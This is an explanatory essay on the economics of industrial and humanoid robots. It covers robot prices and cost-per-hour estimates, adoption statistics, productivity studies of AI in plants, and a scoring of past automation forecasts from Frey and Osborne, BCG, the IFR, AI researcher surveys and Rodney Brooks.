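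However, *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), an article by 越十三 on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that robots from the Chinese company Robotera handled only about 100 items an hour when they started at a logistics centre, and needed half a year of adjustment to reach a skilled worker's 1,200. The published figures don't include the engineers' time. Two engineers at $100 an hour would cost about $200,000 over six months. That is too much to spend on one robot, but only $200 each for a thousand robots that can run the same model. So learned control could save the most money by letting many factories share a cost that each now pays separately.

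### Which tasks are worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this sharing can matter. Earlier studies had mostly examined which tasks AI might be able to do. This one also covers whether a company would save money by using it, for 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as checking products for damage.

The researchers surveyed people who knew the jobs about how accurate a system would have to be. They then estimated the cost of building such a system and running it for five years, and compared that with five years of pay for the same work. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost.

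The bakery was typical. Only 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks went to work that individual companies could automate at a profit. If a single system could do each task for the whole economy, the share would be 88 percent. Svanberg's team doubted that this would happen soon, because getting many companies onto one platform is hard and they may not want to share their data.

The weakest part of the study is its engineering cost of $1.77 million per system, plus $243,000 a year for maintenance, which comes from a single case study. General AI models have improved a lot since then, and a company may now need much less custom work. But Svanberg's team also tried a version with free data, free computing and only $165,000 of initial engineering, and the share rose only to 49 percent. Many tasks are simply too small a part of too few people's jobs. (The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded the work,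 and one of the researchers works for IBM, which sells AI services.)

Several of the same researchers have since built a model in which companies can automate part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that work accounting for about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating for an individual company. The two models differ, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI has become more expensive. Most of the savings come from systems that do part of a task and leave the rest to people, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the earlier ones. The same may well be true of robots. Once a robot can handle ordinary parts, having a worker deal with the bent ones could be cheaper than training the robot until it never needs help.

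Comparable work on robots is scarce. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) covers robotics and many countries, but it combines capability, reliability and cost in a single rating from 0 to 3. A low rating could mean that no machine can do the task, or that one can but is too expensive. Voigt and Haddadin come closer by comparing the cost of a measured robot with wages. Their $12 figure is well below what assembly workers earn in every high-wage country they examined, though their calculation has the gaps described above.

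### What humanoids cost now

Agility Robotics has disclosed the most detailed prices, in a filing for its stock-market listing. According to The Robot Report, the next version of Agility's Digit humanoid is priced at about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or about $400,000 over five years. Customers can also rent the robot for $8,500 a month.

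The price per robot in Agility's largest order is close to the rental price. GeekWire reports that an unnamed customer has signed a three-year contract worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots, or roughly $8,300 per robot per month, although payment depends on Agility reaching certain milestones.

UBTech's Walker S2 costs around $180,000 or $5,000 a month, according to Tuddenham's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?* Some humanoids are much cheaper, but they are not built for factory shifts. Robozaps' *Humanoid Robot Price* lists the Unitree G1, which it classes as a research robot, at $13,500 to $16,000.

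Minevich (2026) calculates in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* that Digit would cost about $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two, and that it would have to run more than 2,700 hours a year to be cheaper than a $30-an-hour worker. With 10 percent interest on the upfront cost, the threshold rises to about 3,100 hours. If Digit also worked at half a person's speed, it would be nearly 6,300.

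Agility told investors in June 2026 that customers could recover the price of the robot in about 1.1 years. 越十三 explains that this assumes the robot works 120 hours a week, with each hour replacing an hour of labour that costs $30.50, and leaves out the cost of deployment and upkeep. Including those costs lengthens the payback to about 1.4 years. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, the payback would take 3.7 years. At full speed on a single shift of 40 hours a week, it would take eight years, three years longer than the robot is supposed to last.

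These prices may not cover Agility's own costs either. Minevich reports that the company had $1.78 million in sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140.2 million.

### The forecasts of $2 and $5 an hour

The best-known forecasts give costs much lower than any available to customers today. The last column doubles each figure to show the cost if a humanoid does half as much work per hour as a person. According to Minevich, JPMorgan estimates that current models work at this rate.

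| Estimate | Cost per robot hour | Main assumptions | Cost at half a person's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's prices, one shift | $40 | $400,000 over five years, no interest | $80 |
| Agility's prices, two shifts | $20 | The same, with 4,000 hours a year | $40 |
| JPMorgan | $10–12 | Two humanoids needed to match one worker | $20–24 |
| IDTechEx, around 2030 | Under $5 | Average price of $37,000, very high use | Under $10 |
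| Roland Berger, 2035 | About $2 | Price of $20,000–30,000 | About $4 |

Minevich points out that Roland Berger's $2 an hour covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. A $25,000 robot that lasts five years and works 4,000 hours a year would add about $1.65 an hour, including interest. The total would be $3.65, or $7.30 if the robot worked at half speed. Both figures are far below an American wage, and would remain so even if integration cost as much as the robot.

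The price is the doubtful part. Roland Berger's own study estimates that the cost of critical parts such as actuators, the motors that move the joints, has to fall by 50 to 90 percent. It also finds that advanced robotic hands currently last less than a year in volume use, whereas five-year calculations are often based on the whole robot lasting five years.

IDTechEx's forecast depends more on how many hours the robot works. At $37,000, the robot alone would cost about $2.40 an hour on two shifts and $4.90 on one, which leaves almost nothing for maintenance, integration or supervision. IDTechEx acknowledges that its figure applies only to heavily used robots and isn't directly comparable with a wage. The average price can also fall because buyers choose more small, cheap humanoids, even if factory models get no cheaper.

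All of these forecasters have a commercial interest in the subject. Roland Berger advises companies that might enter the market, IDTechEx sells market research, and JPMorgan earns fees from financing companies. Minevich's co-author, Navin Chaddha, is a venture capitalist, and their article argues that robot companies should sell work by the hour instead of selling machines.

A rough estimate is much less favourable for the Walker S2, a humanoid that factories can already rent. At $5,000 a month and 4,000 hours a year, it costs $15 an hour before any supervision. UBTech has put the robot's productivity at 30 to 50 percent of a person's, so the work a person does in an hour costs $30 to $50 when the robot does it. That is at best about the same as the cost of an American worker and several times the cost of a Chinese one.

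Companies may still have reasons to try humanoids at these prices. Roland Berger writes that customers often join pilots to help develop the technology rather than to save money, and that existing machines can already do many of the simple jobs being piloted. According to 越十三, as of September 2026 no company had published a humanoid's price, working hours, human interventions and actual savings together for one project.

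## How quickly factories take up robots and AI

A robot that works and costs less than a worker can still take decades to spread, partly because most factories already own machines that do the job. Suppose a new robot line costs $13 an hour for capital and $10 to run, while an older line that needs more workers costs $8 for capital and $20 to run. A company building a new factory compares $23 with $28 and chooses the robots. A company that already has the older line can't get its capital back, so it compares $23 with $20 and keeps the old line until it wears out. A manager who insists on a two-year payback will wait even longer.

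Müller (2025) writes in *World Robotics 2025* that few companies use robots so far, and that integrators, the outside firms that install them, are "quite often the bottleneck". Small and medium-sized companies often lack engineers who understand machine vision or process design, so they depend on integrators. Governments subsidise robots through tax deductions, but Müller points out that these only reach companies that already see robots as a solution to their problems.

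The company also has to show that the installation is safe, which is harder when a learned model controls the robot. The International Federation of Robotics acknowledges that AI makes testing and validation much more complex, according to The Robot Report, and says humanoids need certification under ISO safety standards. If a plant has to repeat some tests whenever it retrains a model, learned control will save less time than the developers' set-up figures suggest.

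### The precedent of electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had raised measured productivity so little, and found a precedent in the electrification of factories. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another 20 years to supply half.

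A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Engineers packed the machines onto several floors to keep them close to the engine. When companies first electrified, many replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy, but the factory worked much as before.

The larger gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. Companies could then build single-storey factories with lighter roofs, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and repair one shaft without stopping a whole floor. But this required new buildings while the old ones were still usable, so the first industries to change were mostly those already expanding. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design such factories. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply in the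 1920s, and David linked about half of that acceleration to electric motors.

A humanoid robot in an existing plant resembles the large motor that turned the old shafts. Robot makers advertise that nobody has to rearrange the workplace, which should help the robots spread. If robots follow the same course as motors, though, most of the gain will come later, from factories designed around them. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a company can send a better AI model to all its robots overnight, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy and install a better motor.

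### Five million robots

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 that year, an increase of 11 percent. China accounted for 354,000 of these, or 59 percent. American factories installed almost 38,500, up 12 percent, and the United States overtook Japan as the second-largest market. (The federation's preliminary American figure was 38,000.)

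Robot buyers differ between countries. The Chinese figures below come from Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and the American ones, which are preliminary, from The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). The world figures are Müller's for 2024.

| Industry | World, 2024 | China, 2025 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
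| Electrical and electronics | 128,899 (24%) | 96,400 (27%) | about 3,000 (8%) |
| Cars and car parts | 126,088 (23%) | 78,900 (22%) | 13,500 (36%) |
| Metal and machinery | 88,777 (16%) | 78,700 (22%) | about 3,000 (8%) |

The American food industry also installed about 3,000 robots, 30 percent more than in 2024, while car makers there bought slightly fewer.

The world's factories had about 1.6 million robots at the end of 2015 and 5.0 million ten years later, an increase of about 12 percent a year ((5.0 ÷ 1.6)^(1/10) ≈ 1.12). Growth has not accelerated since the first robot foundation models appeared around 2023. Müller puts average growth at 11 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, and it was 9 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

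Annual installations show the slowdown more clearly. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, puts them at 254,000 in 2015 and 603,000 in 2025. They reached about 553,000 in 2022, so they grew by 12 percent a year until then and by only 3 percent a year afterwards.

Almost all of the net increase in robot installations in 2025 came from China. Chinese factories installed about 59,000 more robots than in 2024, while the rest of the world together installed about 2,000 more. Installations rose in the United States, India and Brazil, but fell by 19 percent in Japan, 8 percent in Germany and 11 percent in the European Union as a whole. Falls in places that already use so many robots would be surprising if better AI were the main reason for the global increase. China's increase doesn't fit that explanation well either, because it came from electronics, cars, and metal and machinery,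 which have bought robots for years. Installations fell by 92 percent in China's textile industry, where learned control ought to help robots handle limp materials.

These figures don't show how many robots run on learned models, and they don't record when a company puts new software on an old robot arm. But even if every new robot from now on used learned control, factories buying at the 2025 rate would need about four years to install half as many robots as they already have.

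### Which American plants have robots

Most American factories have no robots. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* counts a plant as having robots if it has active robots, has bought any or has spent money on robotic equipment. ITIF's *The Midwest and Great Plains Are Regional Leaders in Industrial Robot Usage* (2022) reports that Iowa had the highest share of plants with robots in 2019, at 18.6 percent, followed by Michigan at 18.5 percent.

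Yet 39.5 percent of Michigan's factory employees were "exposed" to robots, the highest share in the country. The two figures differ because large plants are much more likely to have robots, and everyone at a plant with robots counts as exposed, even those who don't work with them. According to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a blog post that draws on the Economic Census, 1.6 percent of plants with five workers or fewer have robots, compared with 41 percent of plants with at least 1,000.

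Surveys of whole companies show the same pattern. Haltiwanger, Kroff and colleagues (2022) used a 2019 survey that asked more than 300,000 American firms in all industries about AI, robotics, other automatic equipment, specialised software and cloud computing. Few firms used robots or AI, but the firms that did use these technologies were large enough that the share of manufacturing workers exposed to each one ranged from 22 to 72 percent.

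Large plants have an advantage because they can spread the cost of integration over more products. *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments* also shows that a plant is more likely to have robots if others in the same area have them. Markle's *What ‘Robot Hubs’ Mean for the Future of US Manufacturing* adds that robots are highly concentrated in the top tenth of areas, while the bottom half has almost none. One likely reason is that integrators and experienced technicians settle where they have customers, which makes more robots easier to install there and leaves plants elsewhere without help.

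These surveys predate the roughly 110,000 robots that American factories have installed since the 2022 Economic Census, though many of those probably went to plants that already had robots.

### AI use in manufacturing

The newest Census figures on AI cover many uses besides production. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. TechInformed puts the unweighted share at just over 21 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Modern Distribution Management's *Census* reports that AI use in manufacturing was below the national average in the winter survey.

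The Census Bureau counts a factory as an AI user in this survey if its sales office drafts emails with a chatbot. Earlier rates are not directly comparable because the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it changed the wording to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

A 2021 survey of plants gives a better picture of production. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used answers from about 28,500 plants, which were legally required to respond, and found that 22.8 percent used some AI. That is higher than the latest rate for all firms, but the plant survey named several technologies and six functions, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, which probably reminded managers of AI inside software they already had. The difference therefore doesn't show that factories have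 since given AI up. Only 12.6 percent of plants used named technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots, and those technologies covered 2.3 percent of production.

In the survey, 43 percent of plant managers said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 28 percent said they had no use for it, 12 percent cited a lack of expertise, and only 1 percent cited uncertainty about regulation or standards. Safety rules may matter more for robots that share a workspace with people than for the scheduling software and inspection cameras that many of these managers had in mind.

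### The productivity J-curve

Productivity at plants that adopt AI may fall before rising above its starting level, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Part of the fall can be an accounting effect, because companies spend money on training and redesign up front, and statisticians don't record the results as an asset. Plants can also lose output while people learn the new system.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this dip in American factories. They combined the 2021 plant survey with records of output, equipment and employment, and scored each plant on how widely it used AI. Among plants of similar size, industry, management and equipment, those scoring one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) produced 1.3 percent less from the same labour and capital.

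That comparison can't establish that AI caused the loss, so they also compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers didn't. They assumed that this expertise affects a plant's productivity only through how much AI the plant uses. On that assumption, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowers productivity by 44 percent.

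This large estimate rests on a difference of only about 0.08 standard deviations in AI use between plants with and without the expertise barrier. Estimating the effect of a full standard deviation means multiplying the productivity shortfall of the plants without the barrier by twelve, which multiplies any error by the same factor. For instance, a manager who sees no use for AI may not name expertise as a barrier, and that plant may be less productive for unrelated reasons. McElheran's team found no clear productivity difference in two groups where having the expertise did not go with more AI use, which partly eases this concern. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13 percent to one of about 65 percent, and the team says the estimate applies only to marginal adopters, about 3 percent of the plants.

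A separate dataset, which follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, gives a more believable figure for ordinary companies, a loss of about 2 percent for each standard deviation increase in AI use. The researchers assume that no firm used AI in 2012 and compare each firm with its own past, which removes lasting differences between good and bad companies.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8 percent, sales by 0.5 percent and output per worker by 0.3 percent. The gain in output per worker was much smaller than the earlier loss, so the average adopter was probably still behind in 2021. These estimates may be too high because they leave out firms that closed, as McElheran and colleagues acknowledge.

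The average hides a large difference between young and old firms. The table applies the study's estimates to firms of four ages.

| Age of firm | Effect on productivity, 2012–2017 | Effect on output per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | about 0 | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | about 0 |

Young firms gained from the start, while the oldest had the deepest dip and had not recovered by 2021. Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets also lost less than others.

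Older plants seem to have lost ways of working that AI did not replace. After adopting it, they were less likely to review performance figures with production workers or make sure those workers knew the targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping such practices explains about half of the older plants' losses. They cite an earlier study of a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards for managers to collect and act on. A company that replaces such a system with software can lose access to what its workers know about the line. Plants that adopted AI also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests the dip reflected real disruption, not just an accounting effect.

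The study covers AI from before 2022, such as machine vision and predictive maintenance, so robots that run on learned models could cause a shallower dip if they fit into existing work more easily. It also suggests that companies with many plants have an advantage, because AI adoption at one plant raised productivity at the company's other plants. These companies can learn from mistakes at one site before installing the same system at the next, while a company with a single plant bears the whole loss.

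## How past forecasts of factory automation have fared

People have predicted automated factories many times, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to check the predictions. Some were wrong because factories adopted robots slowly, and others because the robots couldn't do the job or could do it only until the product changed.

### How to score a forecast

In August 2011 Terry Gou, then head of the Taiwanese iPhone assembler Foxconn, said the company would have a million robots within three years. Anyone could check this forecast because it gave a number and a date, whereas a forecast that robots will "transform" manufacturing is too vague to test.

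A forecast also needs a firm definition of the event it predicts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who doubts that current humanoids will learn dexterity, has scored his own predictions every year since 2018. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he uses a separate label, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but aren't what people originally promised. His example is Waymo's taxis, which have no driver but get instructions from remote staff when they are stuck. A forecast that robots will work "autonomously" has the same problem if remote operators regularly take over.

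A good forecast should also beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue. Foxconn had about 10,000 robots in 2011, so Gou's plan meant buying around 330,000 a year. Factories worldwide installed about half that many in 2011, which would have been enough to cast doubt on the plan at the time.

The usual measure of accuracy for a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Many expert forecasts give the date by which an event has a 50 percent chance of happening. Even with a perfectly calibrated forecaster, about half of the events won't have happened by the dates given, so one missed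 date is weak evidence of bias.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. This is the best-known number about automation, and it is often wrongly quoted as a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, first judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job in each of 70 occupations. They then fitted a statistical model relating those judgements to traits such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate a probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. "High risk" meant a probability above 70 percent.

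Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not estimating how many jobs companies would actually automate. American factories employed about 12 million people in 2013 and somewhat more in late 2026. That doesn't refute the study, because the study was about what machines could do and the period it covered doesn't end until about 2033.

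Its ratings of individual occupations are easier to check. Hand sewers and telemarketers got 99 percent, and electricians got 15 percent. The ratings for telemarketers and electricians look reasonable, since AI can now hold a sales call and no robot can wire a house. The rating for hand sewers looks much too high, because robots still struggle to sew ordinary clothes 13 years later.

In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that people with the same job title do different things. One machine operator may load parts all day, while another also repairs the machine and trains new staff. They used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks, rather than rating whole occupations, and found that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. However, their model also included workers'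 education and pay, which are at best indirect evidence of whether a machine could do the work.

Neither the 47 percent nor the 9 percent estimate has a firm date, so thirteen years of data can't show which is closer. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, described the 47 percent as jobs "at risk" and noted that many studies had followed. The two estimates differ mostly because researchers treated an occupation either as one job or as many, not because they disagreed about the speed of progress.

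### Counting robots

Forecasts of how many robots factories would buy have done much better. In February 2015, the consultancy BCG predicted in *Takeoff in Robotics Will Power the Next Productivity Surge in Manufacturing* that growth in robot investment would rise from 2–3 percent a year to around 10 percent over the following decade. BCG made estimates for 21 industries in the 25 largest exporters of manufactured goods, taking into account falling robot prices and rising wages.

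Factories installed 254,000 robots in 2015. Growth of 2.5 percent a year would have brought that to 325,000 by 2025, and the 10 percent BCG forecast would have brought it to 659,000. The actual number was 603,000, so BCG was nearly right, although its forecast was for spending and these figures count robots. BCG's description of the existing trend was odd, because installations had almost doubled between 2010 and 2014 as factories recovered from the financial crisis. Extending that growth to 2025 would have given more than a million robots a year.

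BCG expected the number of robots in use to rise from 1.4 million to 4 million by 2025, according to *Robots will perform 25% of industrial work by 2025*, an article on the British site Consultancy.uk. The actual figure was 5 million.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes forecasts in its yearly *World Robotics* report. The table compares six of them with later counts and with the last yearly count the IFR had when it made each forecast.

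| Forecast made in | For the year | Forecast | Later count | Last count at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2018 | 400,000 | 422,000 | 229,000 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 521,000 | about 390,000 | 294,000 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | about 526,000 | 381,000 |
| 2021 | 2024 | 518,000 | 542,000 | 384,000 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 590,000 | 541,000 | 553,000 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | 603,000 | 542,000 |

Three of the federation's forecasts were too high and three were too low. Four of the six were closer than repeating the last count would have been. The largest errors were for 2020 and 2021, mainly because of demand. Car and electronics makers had already cut their orders in 2019, before the pandemic. The forecasts made in 2017 and 2018 followed several years of very fast growth, which the federation expected to continue.

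BCG's forecast of who would buy the robots was less accurate. In a statement PBS quoted, BCG partner Michael Zinser predicted that in five to ten years robots would make financial sense in most industries, and for many small and mid-sized manufacturers. He had some grounds for this, since the cost of using a robotic spot welder had fallen from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014, or about 3.4 percent a year. But ten years later, most small American plants still had no robots. Cheaper welders did little to reduce the cost of integration, which burdens small plants most.

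### The share of work done by machines

BCG also made a more famous prediction that nobody can check. Carrier Management (2015) reported that robots did about 10 percent of the manufacturing tasks that machines could do, and that BCG expected this share to reach about 25 percent by 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Robots replacing human factory workers at faster pace* (2015) gave the figure as "more than 23%" and applied it to jobs instead of tasks. Consultancy.uk's headline gave it as a quarter of all industrial work, omitting the limit to tasks that machines could do.

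No statistical office counts tasks, and the number that machines can do changes as technology improves. Suppose machines can do 100 tasks in a factory and robots do 10 of them. Ten years later, better machines can do 200 tasks and robots do 30. Robots now do three times as many tasks, but their share has risen only from 10 to 15 percent. BCG's forecast that robots would cut labour costs by an average of 16 percent, and by 22 percent in the United States, is no easier to check, because nobody can observe what the same factories would have paid for labour without robots.

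The World Economic Forum's figures come from repeated surveys of employers. In its 2018 *Future of Jobs* report, employers estimated that machines accounted for 29 percent of the hours worked in their companies, and expected 42 percent by 2022. In the 2023 edition, based on a survey from the winter of 2022–23, the share was 34 percent. It had risen by 5 percentage points instead of the expected 13, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

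In the 2020 edition, employers expected machines to do 47 percent of the work by 2025. By then, the Forum had changed the question and added a category for work that people and machines do together. Employers now estimate that machines alone do 22 percent of the work and that people and machines together do 30 percent. The 2020 forecast was therefore far too high if none of the shared work counts as machine work, and slightly too low if all of it does. All these figures are managers' impressions and cover offices as well as factories.

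### The factories that were due back by 2015

In August 2011, Harold Sirkin and colleagues at BCG predicted in *Made in America, Again* that by around 2015 making many goods for North American customers would be as economical in parts of the United States as in China. Their main reason was that Chinese wages were rising by 15 to 20 percent a year. In 2012 BCG added that reshoring and higher exports could create 2.5 to 5 million American jobs by 2020, in factories and in the services that support them.

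The cost forecast was at least partly right, since Chinese wages kept rising quickly, but the jobs forecast was wrong. American factories added about 800,000 jobs between late 2012 and early 2020, including jobs unrelated to reshoring. Even if each of them had supported two more jobs elsewhere, the total would only just have reached the lower end of BCG's range. American imports of goods from China rose from about $400 billion in 2011 to about $540 billion in 2018, the year the first large tariffs on Chinese goods took effect.

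BCG assumed that costs would determine where companies put their factories, but many companies stayed in China for its suppliers or moved to another low-wage country. Sirkin was more cautious about employment when he discussed BCG's robot forecast in 2015, saying that factory workers "will be higher paid but there will be fewer of them".

### Laundry, Lego and a race

AI researchers have given unusually precise forecasts about physical work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. For each of 32 milestones, a random group of about 30 respondents estimated when AI would reach it. Half of them gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and the others gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted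 a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The physical milestones are listed below with the dates at which the average reached 50 percent.

| Milestone | 50 percent date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Early 2022 | Robots fold T-shirts reliably, but their speed relative to shop staff is unproven |
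| Assemble any Lego set from its pieces and instructions, with non-specialised hardware | Late 2024 | Probably not met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot | Early 2028 | In effect met in April 2026 |

The laundry-folding milestone is the hardest to judge. The results from Generalist and Physical Intelligence come near the standard, but neither includes a comparison with a shop employee's speed. The survey asked only when a task would be feasible, which the 2023 version defines as when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, the milestone may already have been met. Even so, it came years later than forecast, because nothing like these results existed in early 2022.

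Building "any" Lego set is a much harder test than folding one type of garment, because some sets have thousands of small parts that the builder has to press together firmly without breaking what is already there. None of the developers of the robot models described earlier has reported a robot doing this.

Researchers had already become more cautious by 2019. In a survey that year, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), 16 people gave a median probability of 55 percent that AI would fold laundry to this standard within ten years, and 22 people gave 58 percent for Lego. That moved the even-odds date for laundry from 2022 to nearly 2029. But the groups were small, and people tend to give later dates when asked how likely something is within a fixed number of years, as these groups were.

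Robots outran humans sooner than forecast. In April 2025 only six robot teams finished the Beijing half-marathon, all in more than two and a half hours and with operators guiding the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A year later a robot from the Chinese company Honor won without remote control in 50:26, compared with the human record of 57:20. At that average pace, it would cover 5 kilometres in 11:57, almost a minute faster than the human road record of 12:49. In August 2026 another robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

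Anyone who scored the survey before 2026 would have listed the race among the missing achievements. Levermore (2023) did so in an assessment for the research group AI Impacts, as did Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine review of the same forecasts. Levermore's average Brier score for the survey was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 that a person would get by answering 50 percent to everything. (Asterisk dates both the race and Lego forecasts to 2026, probably because it used the middle answer instead of the averaged curve. On that reading the race forecast was almost exactly right.)

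The researchers' forecast for laundry was several years too early, but they underestimated progress in mathematics by about 25 years. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, well above the best human score of 90.

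A likely reason is that some tasks are easier for a system to practise than others. Software can check a proof, and a simulated robot can run for thousands of hours overnight because a foot striking a hard road is fairly simple to simulate. It is much harder to simulate how a T-shirt slides and bunches between two fingers. BCG (2026) now warns that demonstrations of coordinated movement can suggest rapid progress while dexterity remains limited.

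### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found no such demonstration. He judged that, overall, he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

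He had predicted that before 2028 robots would not give old people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. By the middle of 2026 he had seen no convincing demonstration of either, and he was confident enough to mark both predictions as correct early.

The scoring of Brooks's predictions is generous, however. "No earlier than 2028" counts as correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster who expects little progress will score well without knowing when anything will happen. A latest date is a harder test, but among his predictions about robot hardware, only dexterous hands have one (2040). Brooks also decides for himself whether a demonstration counts. His record is good evidence that robots improved more slowly than most people expected in 2018, but weak evidence about when they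 will reach any particular level of ability.

He does acknowledge exceptions. Suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, while hands with fingers have improved very slowly.

Brooks has made such forecasts himself. In 1998 he was using a slide with what he calls "pretty much the sales pitch" of today's humanoid companies. From 2012 his company Rethink Robotics sold factories thousands of robots with a humanlike upper body, promising that ordinary workers could teach them new jobs. It closed in 2018 after disappointing sales. The robots were durable and easy to teach, but they were slower and less precise than conventional arms. One in Oregon ran for 35,236 hours before its owner shut it down in late 2025, about 28 times as long as Figure's robots ran at BMW.

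### General Motors, Foxconn, Adidas and the T-shirt

Companies that plan to use robots ought to be better informed than outside forecasters, but some of the largest misses are theirs.

Roger Smith, who chaired General Motors from 1981 to 1990, spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment, hoping automation would let the company overtake its Japanese competitors. In the early 1980s GM planned to have 14,000 robots by 1990. Its showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. According to press reports at the time, robots there sprayed paint on one another and fitted the wrong parts, and the plant ran far below its planned output for many months. The robots of that period had poor vision and couldn't recover from small errors. Sales of the new Cadillacs built at the plant also fell sharply.

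In 1984 GM reopened a closed plant in Fremont, California, as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, with mostly the same workers as before and much less new technology. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos calculated that assembling a car took 19 hours of labour at NUMMI and 31 at an older GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. NUMMI's cars also had a third as many defects. Most of that difference came from how Toyota organised the work, which GM could have copied for far less than the robots cost.

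Foxconn's plan to install a million robots failed mainly because of product variety. In late 2016, two years after Gou's deadline, the company had about 40,000, or 4 percent of the target. A phone contains tiny screws and flexible cables, and its design changes every year, so the company has only months to recover the cost of integrating a robot cell before engineers have to rebuild much of it. Workers could switch to a new model within days. Chinese wages were also still low, so robots had to be cheap as well as capable.

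The Adidas Speedfactories tested whether automation could bring production back to rich countries. The company opened one in Ansbach, Germany, and another near Atlanta between 2016 and 2018. Computerised knitting, robotic cutting and automated assembly were supposed to deliver shoes to nearby customers within days of a design, instead of the many months needed to order them from Asia. Each plant was designed to make up to 500,000 pairs a year, so together they could have made at most about 0.25% of the 400 million or so pairs Adidas sold annually.

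In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both factories within months and use some of their technology at suppliers in China and Vietnam, an arrangement it called more economical and flexible. The machines worked, but they could make only a few kinds of running shoe. The Asian suppliers made the full range and had makers of soles, fabrics and glue close by. Customers valued speed, but evidently not enough to cover the cost of separate factories.

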